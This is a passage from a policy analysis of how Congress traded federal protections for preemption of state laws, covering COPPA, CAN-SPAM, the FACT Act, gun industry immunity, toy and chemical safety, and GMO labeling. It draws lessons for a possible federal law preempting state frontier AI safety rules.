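On 7 October 1998 Senator Dan Coats, who had sponsored the 1996 indecency ban with Exon, proposed denying the benefits of the tax ban to commercial websites that showed material "harmful to minors" without checking ages by credit card, access code or similar means. The Senate had already passed these requirements unanimously in another bill, but Coats explained that the other bill was less likely to become law (Congressional Record, 1998). Senator Chris Dodd added a condition that internet providers offer new customers filtering software, free or for a fee, or lose the benefits too. The Senate agreed by 98 votes to 1, with Patrick Leahy opposed. John McCain, who was managing the bill, had doubts about whether the measure was constitutional but said the courts could decide.

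As in 1996, combining the two bills helped the child protection measure's chances more than the other bill's. Leaders of both chambers had called the tax ban a priority and Clinton had said he would sign it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Mulls Restriction of Online Pornography*. The conditions also burdened the industry little. A pornographic website does not sell internet access, so all it could lose was protection from multiple or discriminatory taxes, and that mattered only if a state tried to impose one. Both conditions remain in the current text, which the Multistate Tax Commission's *Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2023) reproduces.

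The same day, the House passed a much stricter measure, the Child Online Protection Act (COPA), by voice vote. It made it a crime for commercial websites to show such material without first checking that the customer was over 16, with fines of up to $50,000 and six months in prison. The Clinton administration opposed COPA. The same bill contained the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which requires websites to get a parent's consent before they collect personal information from children under 13. COPPA was far less controversial. Its sponsor, Senator Richard Bryan, had revised it with help from the marketing and online industries, and his list of supporters included Disney, AOL, Time Warner and the Direct Marketing Association as well as the American Academy of Pediatrics. That day, eight large web companies also announced a privacy campaign that they hoped would prevent broader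 laws.

Congress put all three measures into the year's omnibus spending bill. The House approved it by 333 votes to 95 after an hour of debate, under a rule that waived every procedural objection, according to ProPublica. Clinton signed it on 21 October. The tax ban applied from 1 October, and COPPA's duties began in April 2000, after the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) wrote the rules.

COPA never took effect. Its sponsors had tried to answer the Supreme Court's objections in *Reno v. ACLU* by covering only commercial websites and using the narrower harmful-to-minors standard, but a federal judge in Philadelphia blocked the law anyway. In 2004 the Supreme Court left the block in place and sent the case back for a trial. It told the lower court to consider two newer laws that might protect children while restricting speech less, according to Media Coalition's *ACLU v. Mukasey*. The judge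 made the block permanent in 2007. An appeals court agreed in 2008, finding that COPA was too broad and too vague and that the government had less restrictive ways to protect children, according to FindLaw's *Am. Civil Liberties Union v. Mukasey* (2008). The Supreme Court refused to hear another appeal in January 2009, which EFF, one of the plaintiffs, said ended the case. Among the alternatives to COPA, the courts gave the most weight to filtering software, the mild measure that Dodd had attached to the tax ban.

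From 2014 Congress mostly renewed the ban on taxing internet access in must-pass spending bills, then made it permanent in a law on trade enforcement. Seven states still taxed internet access in 2016, together collecting $563 million a year, but their exemption ended in June 2020. The Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* cites an estimate that the ban could cost states and cities as much as $6.5 billion a year, assuming that all of them would otherwise charge their normal sales tax. The ban probably helped some poorer people get online, which also benefits existing users. But most of the saving goes to people who would have bought access anyway, and only about 6 percent of people who stayed offline gave cost as the reason.

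### How the courts read COPPA's preemption clause

COPPA bars states from imposing liability that is "inconsistent with the treatment" of the same activities under the federal law. Courts could have read this as replacing all state law on children's online privacy with the FTC's system, or as blocking only state laws that contradict that system. They addressed the question most fully in a case about YouTube.

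Google, which owns YouTube, used persistent identifiers, such as IP addresses, to track users across sites and choose ads for them. Since 2013, FTC rules under COPPA have required a parent's consent before a company collects these identifiers from a child under 13. In 2019 Google and YouTube paid $170 million to settle a complaint by the FTC and New York. A group of children then sued Google and the owners of several YouTube channels. COPPA does not let individuals sue, so the children relied on the privacy and consumer laws of six states.

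The trial judge dismissed the case. She reasoned that private suits over conduct COPPA regulates, brought by people with no duty to cooperate with the FTC, did not fit the way COPPA treats violations, according to Inside Privacy's *California District Court Tosses Kids Data Collection Suit*. The appeals court reversed the dismissal in December 2022 and confirmed its ruling the next July, after asking the FTC for its opinion.

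The Ninth Circuit's *Jones v. Google, LLC* (2023) held that a state law is "inconsistent" if it contradicts the federal rule or gets in its way, which a state law requiring the same thing does not do. Under Google's reading, COPPA would have preempted every state claim about children's online privacy, and Congress would have had no reason to limit the preemption clause to inconsistent laws. The FTC, which had its own interest in being the main enforcer, sided with the children and told the court that Google's reading would create a broad immunity that Congress had never discussed.

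Section 230 also preempts "inconsistent" state laws, and *Zeran* turned that into a very broad immunity. Section 230 specifies when a company is not liable, so almost any state claim against the company contradicts it, while COPPA imposes duties on companies, so a state claim that enforces the same duty is consistent with it. A clause preempting "inconsistent" state laws in an AI bill could therefore preempt very little or a great deal, depending on whether the rest of the bill imposes duties or grants immunity.

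The ruling does not settle whether a state can require more than COPPA does. But the court said that laws that "supplement" a federal rule are consistent with it, which favors the states. Even the trial judge thought that children aged 13 to 16, whom COPPA does not cover, could bring claims under state law. A bill to cover teenagers too, often called COPPA 2.0, was before the Senate in March 2026, according to the Congressional Record's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Act*.

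### 2003: the expiring limits on state credit laws

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 governs companies that collect information on how people repay their debts. Most of it preempts only inconsistent state laws. In 1996 Congress added a list of topics on which states could not impose further requirements, but the list was due to expire at the end of 2003. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2003), states would then have been free to write their own rules on those topics.

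The deadline gave Congress a reason to act. Its committees held long hearings on credit reporting and identity theft, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Consumer's Access to a Free Credit Report*, which led to the Fair and Accurate Credit Transactions Act (FACT Act), signed by President George W. Bush on 4 December 2003. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Fair and Accurate Credit Transactions Act of 2003* shows the committee's priorities. Its bill began with permanent preemption, under the heading "Uniform National Consumer Protection Standards", and covered identity theft later. The final law begins with identity theft and addresses its relation to state law near the end.

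The Act gave people real rights. Consumers Union (2013), the publisher of *Consumer Reports*, lists a free credit report every year, a credit score for a reasonable fee, a free score for mortgage applicants and new rights for victims of identity theft. Lenders also had to meet a higher standard of accuracy. The FTC issued the rule on free reports in June 2004, and the Congressional Research Service's *Implementation of the Fair and Accurate Credit Transactions (FACT) Act of 2003* notes that credit reporting companies must send a report within 15 days of a request. Americans still have the right to a free report every year.

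In exchange, the FACT Act made the limits on the states permanent and extended them to parts of identity theft law. It let seven states, including Colorado and Massachusetts, keep their existing laws on free reports. California passed a financial privacy law in 2003 that let customers stop banks from sharing their information with affiliated companies, but in 2005 a federal appeals court held that one of the limits the FACT Act made permanent preempted part of that law.

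The preemption's expiry date probably helped consumers. Lenders and credit bureaus needed a new law by the end of 2003, so members of Congress who wanted stronger rights could ask for them in return. Making the preemption permanent ended that leverage. But a deadline alone was not enough. The internet tax ban came up for renewal eight times, and the states got little for it beyond the right to tax internet phone calls. In 2003 Congress also faced public alarm about identity theft, which gave members a popular protection to bargain for.

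### 2003: California's spam law and the CAN-SPAM Act

More than 35 states had laws on unsolicited commercial email by 2003, according to Dorsey & Whitney's *New Federal Anti-Spam Law* (2004). Marketers had found a way to comply with nearly all of them, according to Law Journal Newsletters' *Spam Gets Canned* (2003). They gave real contact details, used honest headers and subject lines, stopped writing to people who asked them to, and labeled their messages as advertisements in the few states that required it. In September 2003 California passed a much stricter law, SB 186, which was to take effect on 1 January 2004. It set an opt-in rule, banning marketing email to or from any California address unless the recipient had agreed to receive it. An opt-out rule lets a company write to anybody until that person objects.

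California's SB 186 forced email marketers to lobby Congress for a weaker law that would override it, according to Law Journal Newsletters' *CAN SPAM Act* (2004). FindLaw's *Congressional Cure-All For Consumers' Clogged Inboxes*, written for businesses, attributes the federal bill's strong industry support to preemption. Bush signed the CAN-SPAM Act on 16 December 2003, and it took effect the day SB 186 would have.

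CAN-SPAM allows commercial email until the recipient opts out, and it requires every commercial message to include a way to do so. It also makes it a crime to send bulk email through hacked computers or with false headers. The act overrides state laws that expressly regulate commercial email, except where they prohibit falsehood or deception. The law firm Holland & Knight (2003) told its clients that December that the act had superseded California's spam law. States kept their general laws on trespass, contracts, fraud and computer crime, according to the Congressional Research Service (2004).

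Only the FTC, some other agencies, state officials and internet providers can enforce CAN-SPAM, so individuals lost the power to sue that California's SB 186 would have given them. Appelman (2004), in *New Federal Anti-Spam Law Sets Nationwide Standards for Commercial Email Messages*, called CAN-SPAM a "toothless tiger" that nullified most state laws on spam. Spam kept increasing after the act took effect. SB 186 might not have done much better, because the worst senders were already breaking the law, but it would have given Californians a remedy against legitimate companies.

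CAN-SPAM meets the tests for crowding out more clearly than any other bundle in these years. It removed a stricter duty that was already law and two weeks from taking effect, and people who followed the bill for the industry said this was why companies wanted it. Its exception for state laws on deceptive email did preserve some protection, though. *CAN-SPAM Preempts California Spam Law* (Bronstad, 2009) reported that a Los Angeles judge had held that the act preempted a California rule on false and misleading email, but later California decisions went the other way. PossibleNOW's *Beyond CANSPAM* (2025), a guide for marketers, warns that people in Washington State can recover $500 for each message with a misleading subject line.

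### 2004 and 2005: immunity for the gun industry

In the late 1990s cities and victims of shootings began suing gun makers and dealers under state law, usually for negligence or for creating a public nuisance. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act was a bill to end most of these suits, including those already in court. Its supporters argued that a jury in one state should not make national policy for an industry that sold a legal product. The bill did not set federal safety standards to replace the state claims, so it resembled section 230 more than COPPA. The Senate considered it twice:

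| Date | Vote | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March 2004 | Renew the ban on assault weapons | 52 | 47 |
| 2 March 2004 | Require background checks at gun shows | 53 | 46 |
| 2 March 2004 | Pass the 2004 bill with both additions | 8 | 90 |
| 28 July 2005 | Require a safety lock with each handgun sold | 70 | 30 |
| 29 July 2005 | Exempt lawsuits over injuries to children | 35 | 64 |
| 29 July 2005 | Pass the 2005 bill with the lock requirement | 65 | 31 |

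Hours before the final vote in 2004, the gun lawsuit bill looked almost certain to pass, according to HeraldNet's *Backers kill gun lawsuit bill* (2004). It had the support of a majority of senators, the Bush administration and several large labor unions, according to *Senate Sinks Lawsuit Bill* (2004) by NRA-ILA, the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association (NRA), the main gun owners' group. The Senate then adopted Senator Dianne Feinstein's amendment to renew a ten-year-old federal ban on certain semi-automatic weapons, which was due to expire that September. About a dozen Republicans voted for the ban, background checks at gun shows or both, according to CBS News. The NRA asked senators to vote the whole bill down. Larry Craig, its chief sponsor, said the amendments had "so dramatically wounded" it that it should not pass, and nearly all of its supporters joined its opponents in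 voting it down.

In *NRA Statement on S.1805*, NRA leaders LaPierre and Cox (2004) called the amendments "poison pill" additions and said they had always insisted on a clean bill. (This Cox was the NRA's chief lobbyist, not the congressman who wrote section 230.) Senator Charles Schumer, who opposed the immunity, was pleased with the result. The strict amendments delayed the immunity by more than a year, but the assault weapons ban still expired in September, and the gun show checks did not become law.

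The 2005 bill took on a much milder addition, Senator Herb Kohl's amendment requiring dealers to provide a locking device with every handgun they sold. The NRA and the White House signaled they would not oppose it, according to the Milwaukee Journal Sentinel (2005), and both chambers had passed versions of it before. NRA-ILA's *Clarification Of S. 397 Amendments* (2005) reassured members that owners would not have to use the lock and that the rule did not apply to rifles or shotguns. The final text also gave handgun owners who used a lock immunity from these lawsuits. ProPublica's *Senate Vote 207* shows that 30 of the 55 Republicans opposed the lock amendment, but nearly all of them voted for the bill the next day.

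The amendment to exempt suits over injured children would have allowed some of the lawsuits that the bill was meant to block. NRA-ILA's *Roll Call Vote On The Lautenberg Amendment to S. 397* (2005) records its defeat. The House passed the Senate's bill in October by 283 votes to 144, and Bush signed it the same month.

The two attempts suggest that sponsors of preemption will accept an addition if they want the preemption more than they object to the addition. The lock cost the gun industry very little. But supporters of the immunity objected to the assault weapons ban more than they wanted the immunity, especially as they could try again after an election. Similarly, the sponsors of a frontier AI preemption bill would probably accept a child safety measure that AI companies can tolerate, but mandatory testing before release, or the power to block a model, might make them drop the bill. The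 state laws would then survive for a while, as the lawsuits did, but there would be no federal testing rule.

The lock and the ban may explain less than they seem to, because other things changed between the two votes. Republicans went from 51 Senate seats in 2004 to 55 in 2005, taking six from Democrats in the November election and losing two. One of the six had belonged to John Edwards, who voted for the assault weapons ban. Three switched votes would have defeated the ban in March 2004, so it probably no longer had a majority after the election. NRA-ILA (2004) had told gun owners after the bill's defeat to look forward to that election. The ban had also expired by 2005, and reviving a law is harder than renewing one.

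The Senate's leaders also ran the second debate more tightly. Bill Frist, the majority leader, had two amendments of his own pending, according to the Congressional Record. The Senate limits how many can be pending at once, so other senators had difficulty getting a vote without an agreement with him. The Senate did not vote on the ban in 2005. There is also little sign that the bill passed because of the lock amendment. Kohl had been undecided before his amendment passed and then voted yes, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 109th Congress* (2005). But the bill received 65 votes, five more than the Senate's 60-vote threshold, and the 2004 version had majority support before anyone amended it.

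The immunity and the lock rule are both still law. One of the Act's exceptions allows suits against a company that knowingly broke a law on how guns are sold or marketed. Families of children killed at the Sandy Hook school in Connecticut used it to sue Remington, the maker of the rifle, under the state's unfair trade practices law, and settled for $73 million in 2022. As with deceptive email, the states' remaining power depended on an exception that got far less attention than the main bill.

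### The case for the bargains

Uniformity had practical value in these industries. An email address does not show where its owner lives, so a company could not easily tell which state's rules applied to a message, and Congress gave this as a reason for CAN-SPAM. The same was true of Wyden's fruit order. The argument is weaker for spam, because marketers had been complying with dozens of state laws by following one set of practices. That approach became unworkable only when California adopted a stricter rule. The industry was really objecting to that rule, and a federal opt-in law would have been just as uniform as the opt-out law Congress passed.

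The better argument is that these laws gave rights to people whose states had not acted. Only seven states had free credit report laws for the FACT Act to preserve, so most Americans gained a new right to free reports. COPPA was the first federal privacy protection for internet users, and state attorneys general can enforce it in federal court. Oxley (2003), the Republican who chaired the House committee behind the FACT Act, praised its measures against identity theft and inaccurate credit reports, and those measures did help consumers. CAN-SPAM gave people in states with no spam law the right to refuse further messages, but it took a stronger right away from Californians.

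How much Congress needed to preempt the states to get these rights varied by law. Disney and AOL supported COPPA even though it preempted very little, at least as the Ninth Circuit later read it. Lenders might have fought the FACT Act's new rights if the Act had let existing preemption expire. Without preemption, CAN-SPAM would have lacked the feature marketers wanted most.

The argument about national rights is harder to make for frontier AI. A Colorado law on free credit reports did nothing for people in Ohio, but a safety framework that California requires of an AI developer covers the same model Ohioans use, so they already get much of the benefit. A federal law that replaced the state rules with weaker ones would therefore leave people worse off in every state, including those without their own law.

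## 2008 to May 2025: strict protections, and protections passed without preemption

Congress replaced a strict state rule with a weaker federal one in the 2003 spam law, and did so again in 2016 with Vermont's labeling rule for genetically modified food. Four other laws passed between 2008 and May 2025 took different approaches. A toy law set strict national limits, a chemicals law delayed most preemption until the federal regulator had acted, and two laws on online sexual exploitation left state law in place or gave states more power.

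### 2008: lead limits and compulsory tests for toys

In the summer of 2007, Mattel and other companies recalled millions of toys, many of them made in China, because of lead paint and other hazards. The federal regulator, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), had been losing staff for years and had lost its quorum, the minimum number of commissioners it needs to write rules or order recalls. The recalls and the agency's weakness led Congress to pass a general reform, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008*.

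Congress wrote the limits into the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008 instead of leaving them to the agency. The act limited lead in products for children aged 12 and under to 600 parts per million from February 2009, 300 from August 2009 and 100 from August 2011. It lowered the limit for lead in paint from 600 parts per million to 90. It also banned toys with more than 0.1 percent of any of three phthalates, chemicals that soften plastic, and banned three more from some products until a scientific panel had reviewed them.

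It also required independent testing. Before a company can import or sell a children's product covered by a safety rule, an accredited laboratory must test samples, and the company must certify that the product complies. The manufacturer hires the laboratory, as AI developers will hire their auditors in Illinois, but the CPSC accredits and audits the laboratories and can withdraw accreditation from one that gives in to pressure from a manufacturer. A manufacturer's own laboratory can qualify only if the manufacturer has no influence over its work and its testing protects children at least as well as an independent laboratory's would. No state frontier AI law has a comparable system.

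Congress also strengthened the regulator. The act raised the maximum fine for a series of related violations from $1.8 million to $15 million. It authorized a budget of $118 million for 2010, compared with the $80 million the president had requested for 2009. It also protected employees from retaliation for reporting violations and gave state attorneys general express power to seek court orders against companies that break the federal rules.

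### What the toy law preempted

According to CPSC guidance, the new limits on lead, phthalates and all-terrain vehicles override state rules, so states cannot set stricter ones. The federal limits were strict, however. California passed a law in 2007 banning six phthalates from toys starting in January 2009, and the federal ban covered the same six at the same 0.1 percent limit. Californians therefore lost little when federal law took over, and children in states without a ban gained much more protection.

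The act also turned the toy industry's voluntary safety standard into a binding federal one. States could keep their existing toy safety rules if they filed them with the CPSC within 90 days. A state that wants a stricter rule later can apply for an exemption, and the CPSC must grant it if the rule gives significantly more protection without unduly burdening trade between states.

Section 231 of the act bars the CPSC from widening or narrowing preemption through its rules or the introductions to them, and from interpreting its statutes as blocking state suits for damages. In 2006 the CPSC had written in the introduction to a mattress flammability rule that it expected the rule to override state court decisions as well as state regulations. Such statements can matter in court, since the Supreme Court gave weight to a federal agency's views when it blocked the Honda airbag suit in 2000. Section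 231 also protects state warning requirements in effect on 31 August 2003, which preserves California's Proposition 65, a 1986 law that requires warnings about chemicals that cause cancer or birth defects.

### Why the strict limits survived

The CPSC's lawyers concluded that the act's lead limits applied to goods already on the shelves, and a federal court read the phthalate ban the same way. Shops had to withdraw stock that had been legal when they bought it, and charity shops risked breaking the law by selling old toys. Small toymakers could not afford to test every product. Bicycles and children's off-road vehicles needed parts that contained more lead than the limit allowed, and the CPSC found that the act gave it almost no power to exempt them. These complaints come from *Fixing the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act* (Duvall, Yeung and Zilioli, 2011), by three lawyers writing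 for businesses. Anne Northup, a CPSC commissioner, told a Senate subcommittee that the act had "almost nothing to do with improving safety".

In 2011 Representative Mary Bono Mack introduced a bill to loosen the act. Democrats thought it went too far, and it stalled. A narrower bill passed the House by 421 votes to 2 and the Senate without objection on the same day. President Barack Obama signed it on 12 August, two days before the 100 parts per million limit was due to start. The safety group Kids In Danger, in *President Signs H.R. 2715 to Amend CPSIA* (2011), said the first bill would have gutted key protections but called the final one "narrowly tailored".

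The 2011 amendments applied the lead limit of 100 parts per million (ppm) only to goods made after it took effect, and exempted most used products, off-road vehicles and ordinary books. Bicycles received a permanent limit of 300 ppm. The CPSC had to find cheaper tests for small manufacturers or exempt them from testing, but this relief did not cover lead paint, cribs or small parts. The amendments kept the 100 ppm limit, compulsory testing and the higher fines.

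Three features of the act explain why. First, Congress had set numbers and dates that applied unless the CPSC made a formal finding against them. In July 2011 the CPSC voted 3 to 2 that it lacked evidence that manufacturers could not meet the limit of 100 parts per million, so the limit took effect. If the CPSC had been left to write the limit itself, the same divided commission might have delayed it for years. Second, the limits regulate metal and plastic, not speech, so they avoided the First Amendment challenges that ended the two online indecency laws. Third, the loudest complaints were about books, bicycles and secondhand clothes, which Congress could exempt without changing the main rules. John Dingell, who had helped write the House version, blamed the Senate for the problems and told the House that "we have been trying to fix the mess ever since", according to the Congressional Record.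 He wanted to repair the act, not repeal it.

The limits are still law, and since July 2026 importers have had to file their safety certificates electronically, according to the CPSC (2026). But the CPSC lost its quorum again and regained it only in September 2026, when a second new commissioner took office, according to its *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026). After more than a year of cuts, former staff fear that the agency is weaker than ever, according to Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken* (2026). State attorneys general can still sue to enforce the rules, which matters more when the federal agency is short of staff.

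### 2016: preemption that waits for the regulator

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA) gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) power over industrial chemicals, but the EPA could rarely use it. In 1991, a federal appeals court threw out most of the agency's asbestos ban. States such as California wrote their own restrictions, and chemical companies began to want a stronger federal system that would override the state rules.

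By 2012, Senator Frank Lautenberg had introduced bills to reform TSCA in five consecutive Congresses, according to *What the New TSCA Has Accomplished*. His bills let states set stricter rules, and the last one passed its committee on a party-line vote but went no further. In May 2013, days before he died, Lautenberg agreed with the Republican David Vitter on a new version that broadly preempted state law. Vitter and the Democrat Tom Udall then spent three years revising it. Preemption was the most contentious issue, according to the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF, 2015), with positions ranging from no preemption at all to a complete federal takeover on the day of enactment. A rival bill would have removed the preemption already in the 1976 law, according to a Congressional Research Service comparison.

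Obama signed the Lautenberg Act on 22 June 2016, according to TURI's *TSCA Preemption Provisions*, a fact sheet from a Massachusetts institute on toxic chemicals. Under the act, the states' power over a chemical changes as the federal review proceeds:

1. The EPA names the chemical a high priority, which starts its review. States can still restrict the chemical.
2. Within six months, the EPA publishes the scope of the review. From that day states cannot adopt new restrictions on the chemical, though they can enforce the ones they already have. Lawyers call this "pause preemption".
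3. The EPA has three years from the start to finish, and can take six months more. The pause ends when it publishes the review or when the deadline passes, whichever comes first.
4. If the EPA finds an unreasonable risk, it must write a rule to control it, normally within two years. States can act in the meantime.
5. When the rule takes effect, it overrides state restrictions that deal with the same uses and risks. A formal decision that the chemical poses no unreasonable risk has the same effect.

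Some state rules remain in force even after the last step. The act preserves restrictions on particular chemicals that states adopted before 22 April 2016, and anything a state does under a law that was in effect on 31 August 2003. The second exception lets California keep adding chemicals to its Proposition 65 list. States can also keep certain rules on air, water and waste, and can require reports or monitoring that the federal government does not. They can ask the EPA for a waiver from the pause, and the waiver takes effect automatically if the agency does not decide in time.

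The pause is the weakest part of the design because it stops new state restrictions on the chemicals that the EPA considers most urgent, while the federal government has not restricted them either. A final decision can also leave people with less protection, since a federal finding that a chemical is safe overrides a later state ban. But the pause ends by a fixed deadline, whether or not the EPA has finished its work.

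The first ten chemicals that the EPA reviewed were exempt from the pause. In December 2019, the EPA named 20 high-priority chemicals. It had published the scopes of those reviews by September 2020, so the pause had to end by mid-2023. The EPA had finished none of the 20 reviews by then. Bloomberg Law's *Delays in EPA's Chemical Risk Analyses Invite State Regulations* (2026) reported that a missed deadline had left the states free to regulate more than a dozen chemicals, although few had done so.

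By May 2026 the EPA had finished at least 21 reviews in ten years. It completed the first ten by January 2021, apart from a second part on asbestos, and four more by January 2025, including formaldehyde. In January 2026 it announced the review of 1,3-butadiene, which is used to make synthetic rubber (Bergeson & Campbell, *EPA Publishes Final Risk Evaluation for 1,3-Butadiene*, 2026). Reviews of five phthalates followed a day later (National Law Review, *EPA Completes Risk Evaluation for Five Phthalates*, 2026), and the review of 1,2-dichloroethane followed in May. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell counted 38 chemicals at some stage of the process, out of more than 40,000 in commercial use.

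Congress permanently banned three of those five phthalates from toys in 2008. The ban took effect in six months because Congress had named the chemicals and set the limit itself. The EPA took six years to review the same chemicals in other products, and it still has to write rules for them. Courts can also send its rules back, as the Ninth Circuit did with one on decaBDE, a flame retardant, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update*.

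The missed deadlines hurt people in states without their own rules. But because preemption depended on federal action, the EPA's delays did not take away the protections other states had adopted.

### 2016: Vermont's food labels

Vermont passed a law in 2014, effective 1 July 2016, that required labels on food made with genetic engineering. It was a disclosure rule, not a safety rule, since federal regulators considered the approved products safe to eat. General Mills and other large companies decided to label their products nationwide instead of packaging them separately for one small state.

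Food companies first sought preemption while offering almost nothing in return. In July 2015 the House passed a bill that blocked state labels and left disclosure voluntary, but a similar bill failed in the Senate in March 2016, getting 48 of the 60 votes it needed, with 49 against. Senators Pat Roberts and Debbie Stabenow then negotiated a compromise that made disclosure compulsory nationwide. Congress passed it as the *National Bioengineered Food Disclosure Standard* (2016) by attaching it to an unrelated bill, whose official title is still about reauthorizing the National Sea Grant College Program. The disclosure requirement helped preemption pass, and supporters of child safety protections fear that those protections will do the same in an AI package.

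Obama signed the law on 29 July 2016, four weeks after Vermont's took effect. The federal law has two preemption clauses. One bars state labeling requirements that differ from the standard that the U.S. Department of Agriculture (USDA) was to write, so a court might have read it as taking effect only once the standard existed. The other, in a separate part of the law, bars states from requiring labels on whether food is genetically engineered and does not mention the standard. The lawyers Harrison and Jackson (2017) concluded that this clause applied immediately. Keller and Heckman likewise told food companies in *President Obama Signs S. 764 into Law* that the federal law "clearly preempts" Vermont's. Vermont stopped enforcing its law.

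The federal duty came much later. Congress gave the USDA two years to write the rule, and the department published it in December 2018, almost five months late. Companies did not have to comply until January 2022. The federal rule is also weaker than Vermont's law. Companies can use a scannable code instead of words on the package, and the USDA has no power to recall products that lack the disclosure. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Bioengineered Food Disclosure Standard* (2020) explains that the rule uses the term "bioengineered", which the 2016 law defines, and that the law does not address "genetically engineered" or "GMO", terms that shoppers may know better.

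Congress passed the two 2016 laws within weeks of each other, but they treated the states very differently:

| | Chemical safety (Lautenberg Act) | Food labeling |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | 22 June 2016 | 29 July 2016 |
| Existing state rules | Kept, if adopted before 22 April 2016 | Vermont's ended on 29 July 2016 |
| New state rules blocked | By September 2020, for 20 chemicals under review | From 29 July 2016, for all labels on genetic engineering |
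| Federal deadline | Mid-2023 at the latest for those 20 reviews | 29 July 2018 for the USDA's rule |
| What happened | EPA missed the deadline | USDA published the rule in December 2018 |
| Effect of missing the deadline | States could regulate again | None; states stayed blocked |
| Federal duty in force | March 2024 for the first rule that followed a full review, on asbestos (final rule) | 1 January 2022 |

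For nearly five and a half years, neither Vermont nor the federal government required food companies to disclose genetic engineering. The case meets the test for crowding out because the text of the federal law ended a stricter duty already in force. Many shoppers outside Vermont gained a right to information that their own states had never given them, but that right was weaker than Vermont's and arrived late.

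The difference in timing would matter even more for AI. If a federal frontier AI law took effect in January 2027 and copied the food law's schedule, it would end the duties in California, New York and Illinois at once and not replace them until around mid-2032. If it followed the chemical law instead, the three state laws would stay in force until an equivalent federal rule took effect. Even then, most of their requirements might survive. The chemical law always lets states demand information that the federal government does not already collect, and the state AI laws largely require frameworks, reports and incident notices.

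### 2018 and 2025: two laws without a preemption trade

By 2018 the best-known test of section 230's limits involved Backpage, a classified advertising website. Three young women sued it because traffickers had advertised them there for sex when they were under 18. In 2016 a federal appeals court in Boston held that section 230 protected the company. A Senate investigation then found that Backpage had edited advertisements to remove words suggesting that the person for sale was a child.

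Congress responded with FOSTA, which President Donald Trump signed in April 2018. It lets victims sue a website under federal trafficking law if the site's own conduct broke that law, and lets states prosecute websites for conduct that would be a federal trafficking crime. It also created a federal crime of running a website with the intent to promote prostitution. FOSTA returned to the states some of the power that section 230 had taken away, which is the opposite of preemption. Technology companies resisted at first, but their main trade group supported the Senate version after negotiators narrowed it. Ron Wyden, who had written section 230 with Cox, was one of two senators to vote against FOSTA.

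FOSTA has had less effect than its supporters hoped. Federal authorities seized Backpage using older laws, days before Trump signed the act, and by early 2021 prosecutors had used the new criminal offense in only one case. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit held that victims must show that the website itself knowingly took part in trafficking, which is hard to prove. Critics also argue that sex workers lost safer ways to find and screen clients, because Craigslist and other sites closed whole sections to avoid legal risk. FOSTA shows that Congress can narrow an immunity without giving the industry anything in exchange, but the exception was small.

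Publishing intimate images without the subject's consent became a federal crime on 19 May 2025, when Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The act also covers deepfakes, which are realistic fakes usually made with AI. Platforms had another year to set up a process for removing the images at the victim's request, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). They must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make a reasonable effort to find identical copies. The FTC enforces this duty.

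The act contains no preemption clause, so victims can also use state laws, as the National Association of Attorneys General notes in *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*. But the act protects platforms from any claim over material they removed in good faith, which would block a state suit by someone whose lawful picture was taken down. Section 230 also still limits what states can demand of platforms, so the state laws that work alongside the act are mainly those that punish the person who posted the image.

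Bundling did not help the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Negotiators included it in a year-end spending bill in December 2024, but party leaders dropped it when they cut the bill down after Elon Musk and Trump attacked it. The Senate passed the Act unanimously as a separate bill in February 2025 (Zweifel-Keegan and Bushey, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*), and the House passed it in April.

### Do popular protections need preemption to pass?

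The votes suggest that they often do not:

| Law | House | Senate | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy safety, 2008 | 424–1 | 89–3 | Strict federal ceilings, with exceptions |
| Chemical safety, 2016 | 403–12 | Voice vote | Preemption after federal action, plus a pause |
| Food labeling, 2016 | 306–117 | 63–30 | Preemption on signing |
| FOSTA, 2018 | 388–25 | 97–2 | More state power |
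| TAKE IT DOWN, 2025 | 409–2 | Unanimous | No preemption clause |

The law with the most abrupt preemption had by far the narrowest support, and the two that returned power to the states or left state power unchanged passed almost unopposed. But the table includes only bills that became law. The Kids Online Safety Act, which would have imposed a duty of care on social media companies, passed the Senate 91 to 3 in July 2024 and never received a vote in the House. Leaders may be more willing to schedule a popular bill if an industry also wants it.

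Lautenberg's chemical reform bills failed for years while they left states free to be stricter, and the effort revived when he accepted preemption. Chemical companies had a lot to lose from federal reviews of thousands of products, and no single scandal was forcing Congress to act. The toy recalls of 2007 did, so toymakers had little room to demand concessions. Uniform rules probably made the toy law easier for them to accept, but those rules were strict. FOSTA and the TAKE IT DOWN Act burdened large technology companies relatively little. FOSTA was aimed at a few websites, and before the TAKE IT DOWN Act, major platforms already had systems for removing copyrighted material on request.

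Frontier AI rules share features with both groups. They cover few companies, most of which already publish safety frameworks, so the direct cost of a federal version of the state laws would be small compared with that of reviewing thousands of chemicals. This suggests Congress may not need preemption to pass transparency and incident reporting rules. Stricter measures, such as tests that a model must pass before release or the independent audits in some 2026 federal bills, would cost developers more and could delay their products. AI companies would probably fight these measures as hard as chemical companies fought Lautenberg's early bills.

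Child safety laws also had more public alarm behind them than frontier AI safety rules do. Lead-painted toys and fake nude pictures of schoolgirls had identifiable victims, whose families spoke to Congress. The crib section of the 2008 act is named after Danny Keysar, a toddler who died in 1998 when a recalled crib collapsed at his child care home, and whose parents founded Kids In Danger. Laws on catastrophic AI risk are meant to prevent the first such disaster, so their supporters have no comparable victims. They are therefore more likely than child safety advocates to need a trade with industry. If they do, the toy and chemical laws are better models than the food law, because each tied the loss of state power to a federal rule that was strict or already in force.

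## May to December 2025: the attempts to block state AI laws and the exception for children

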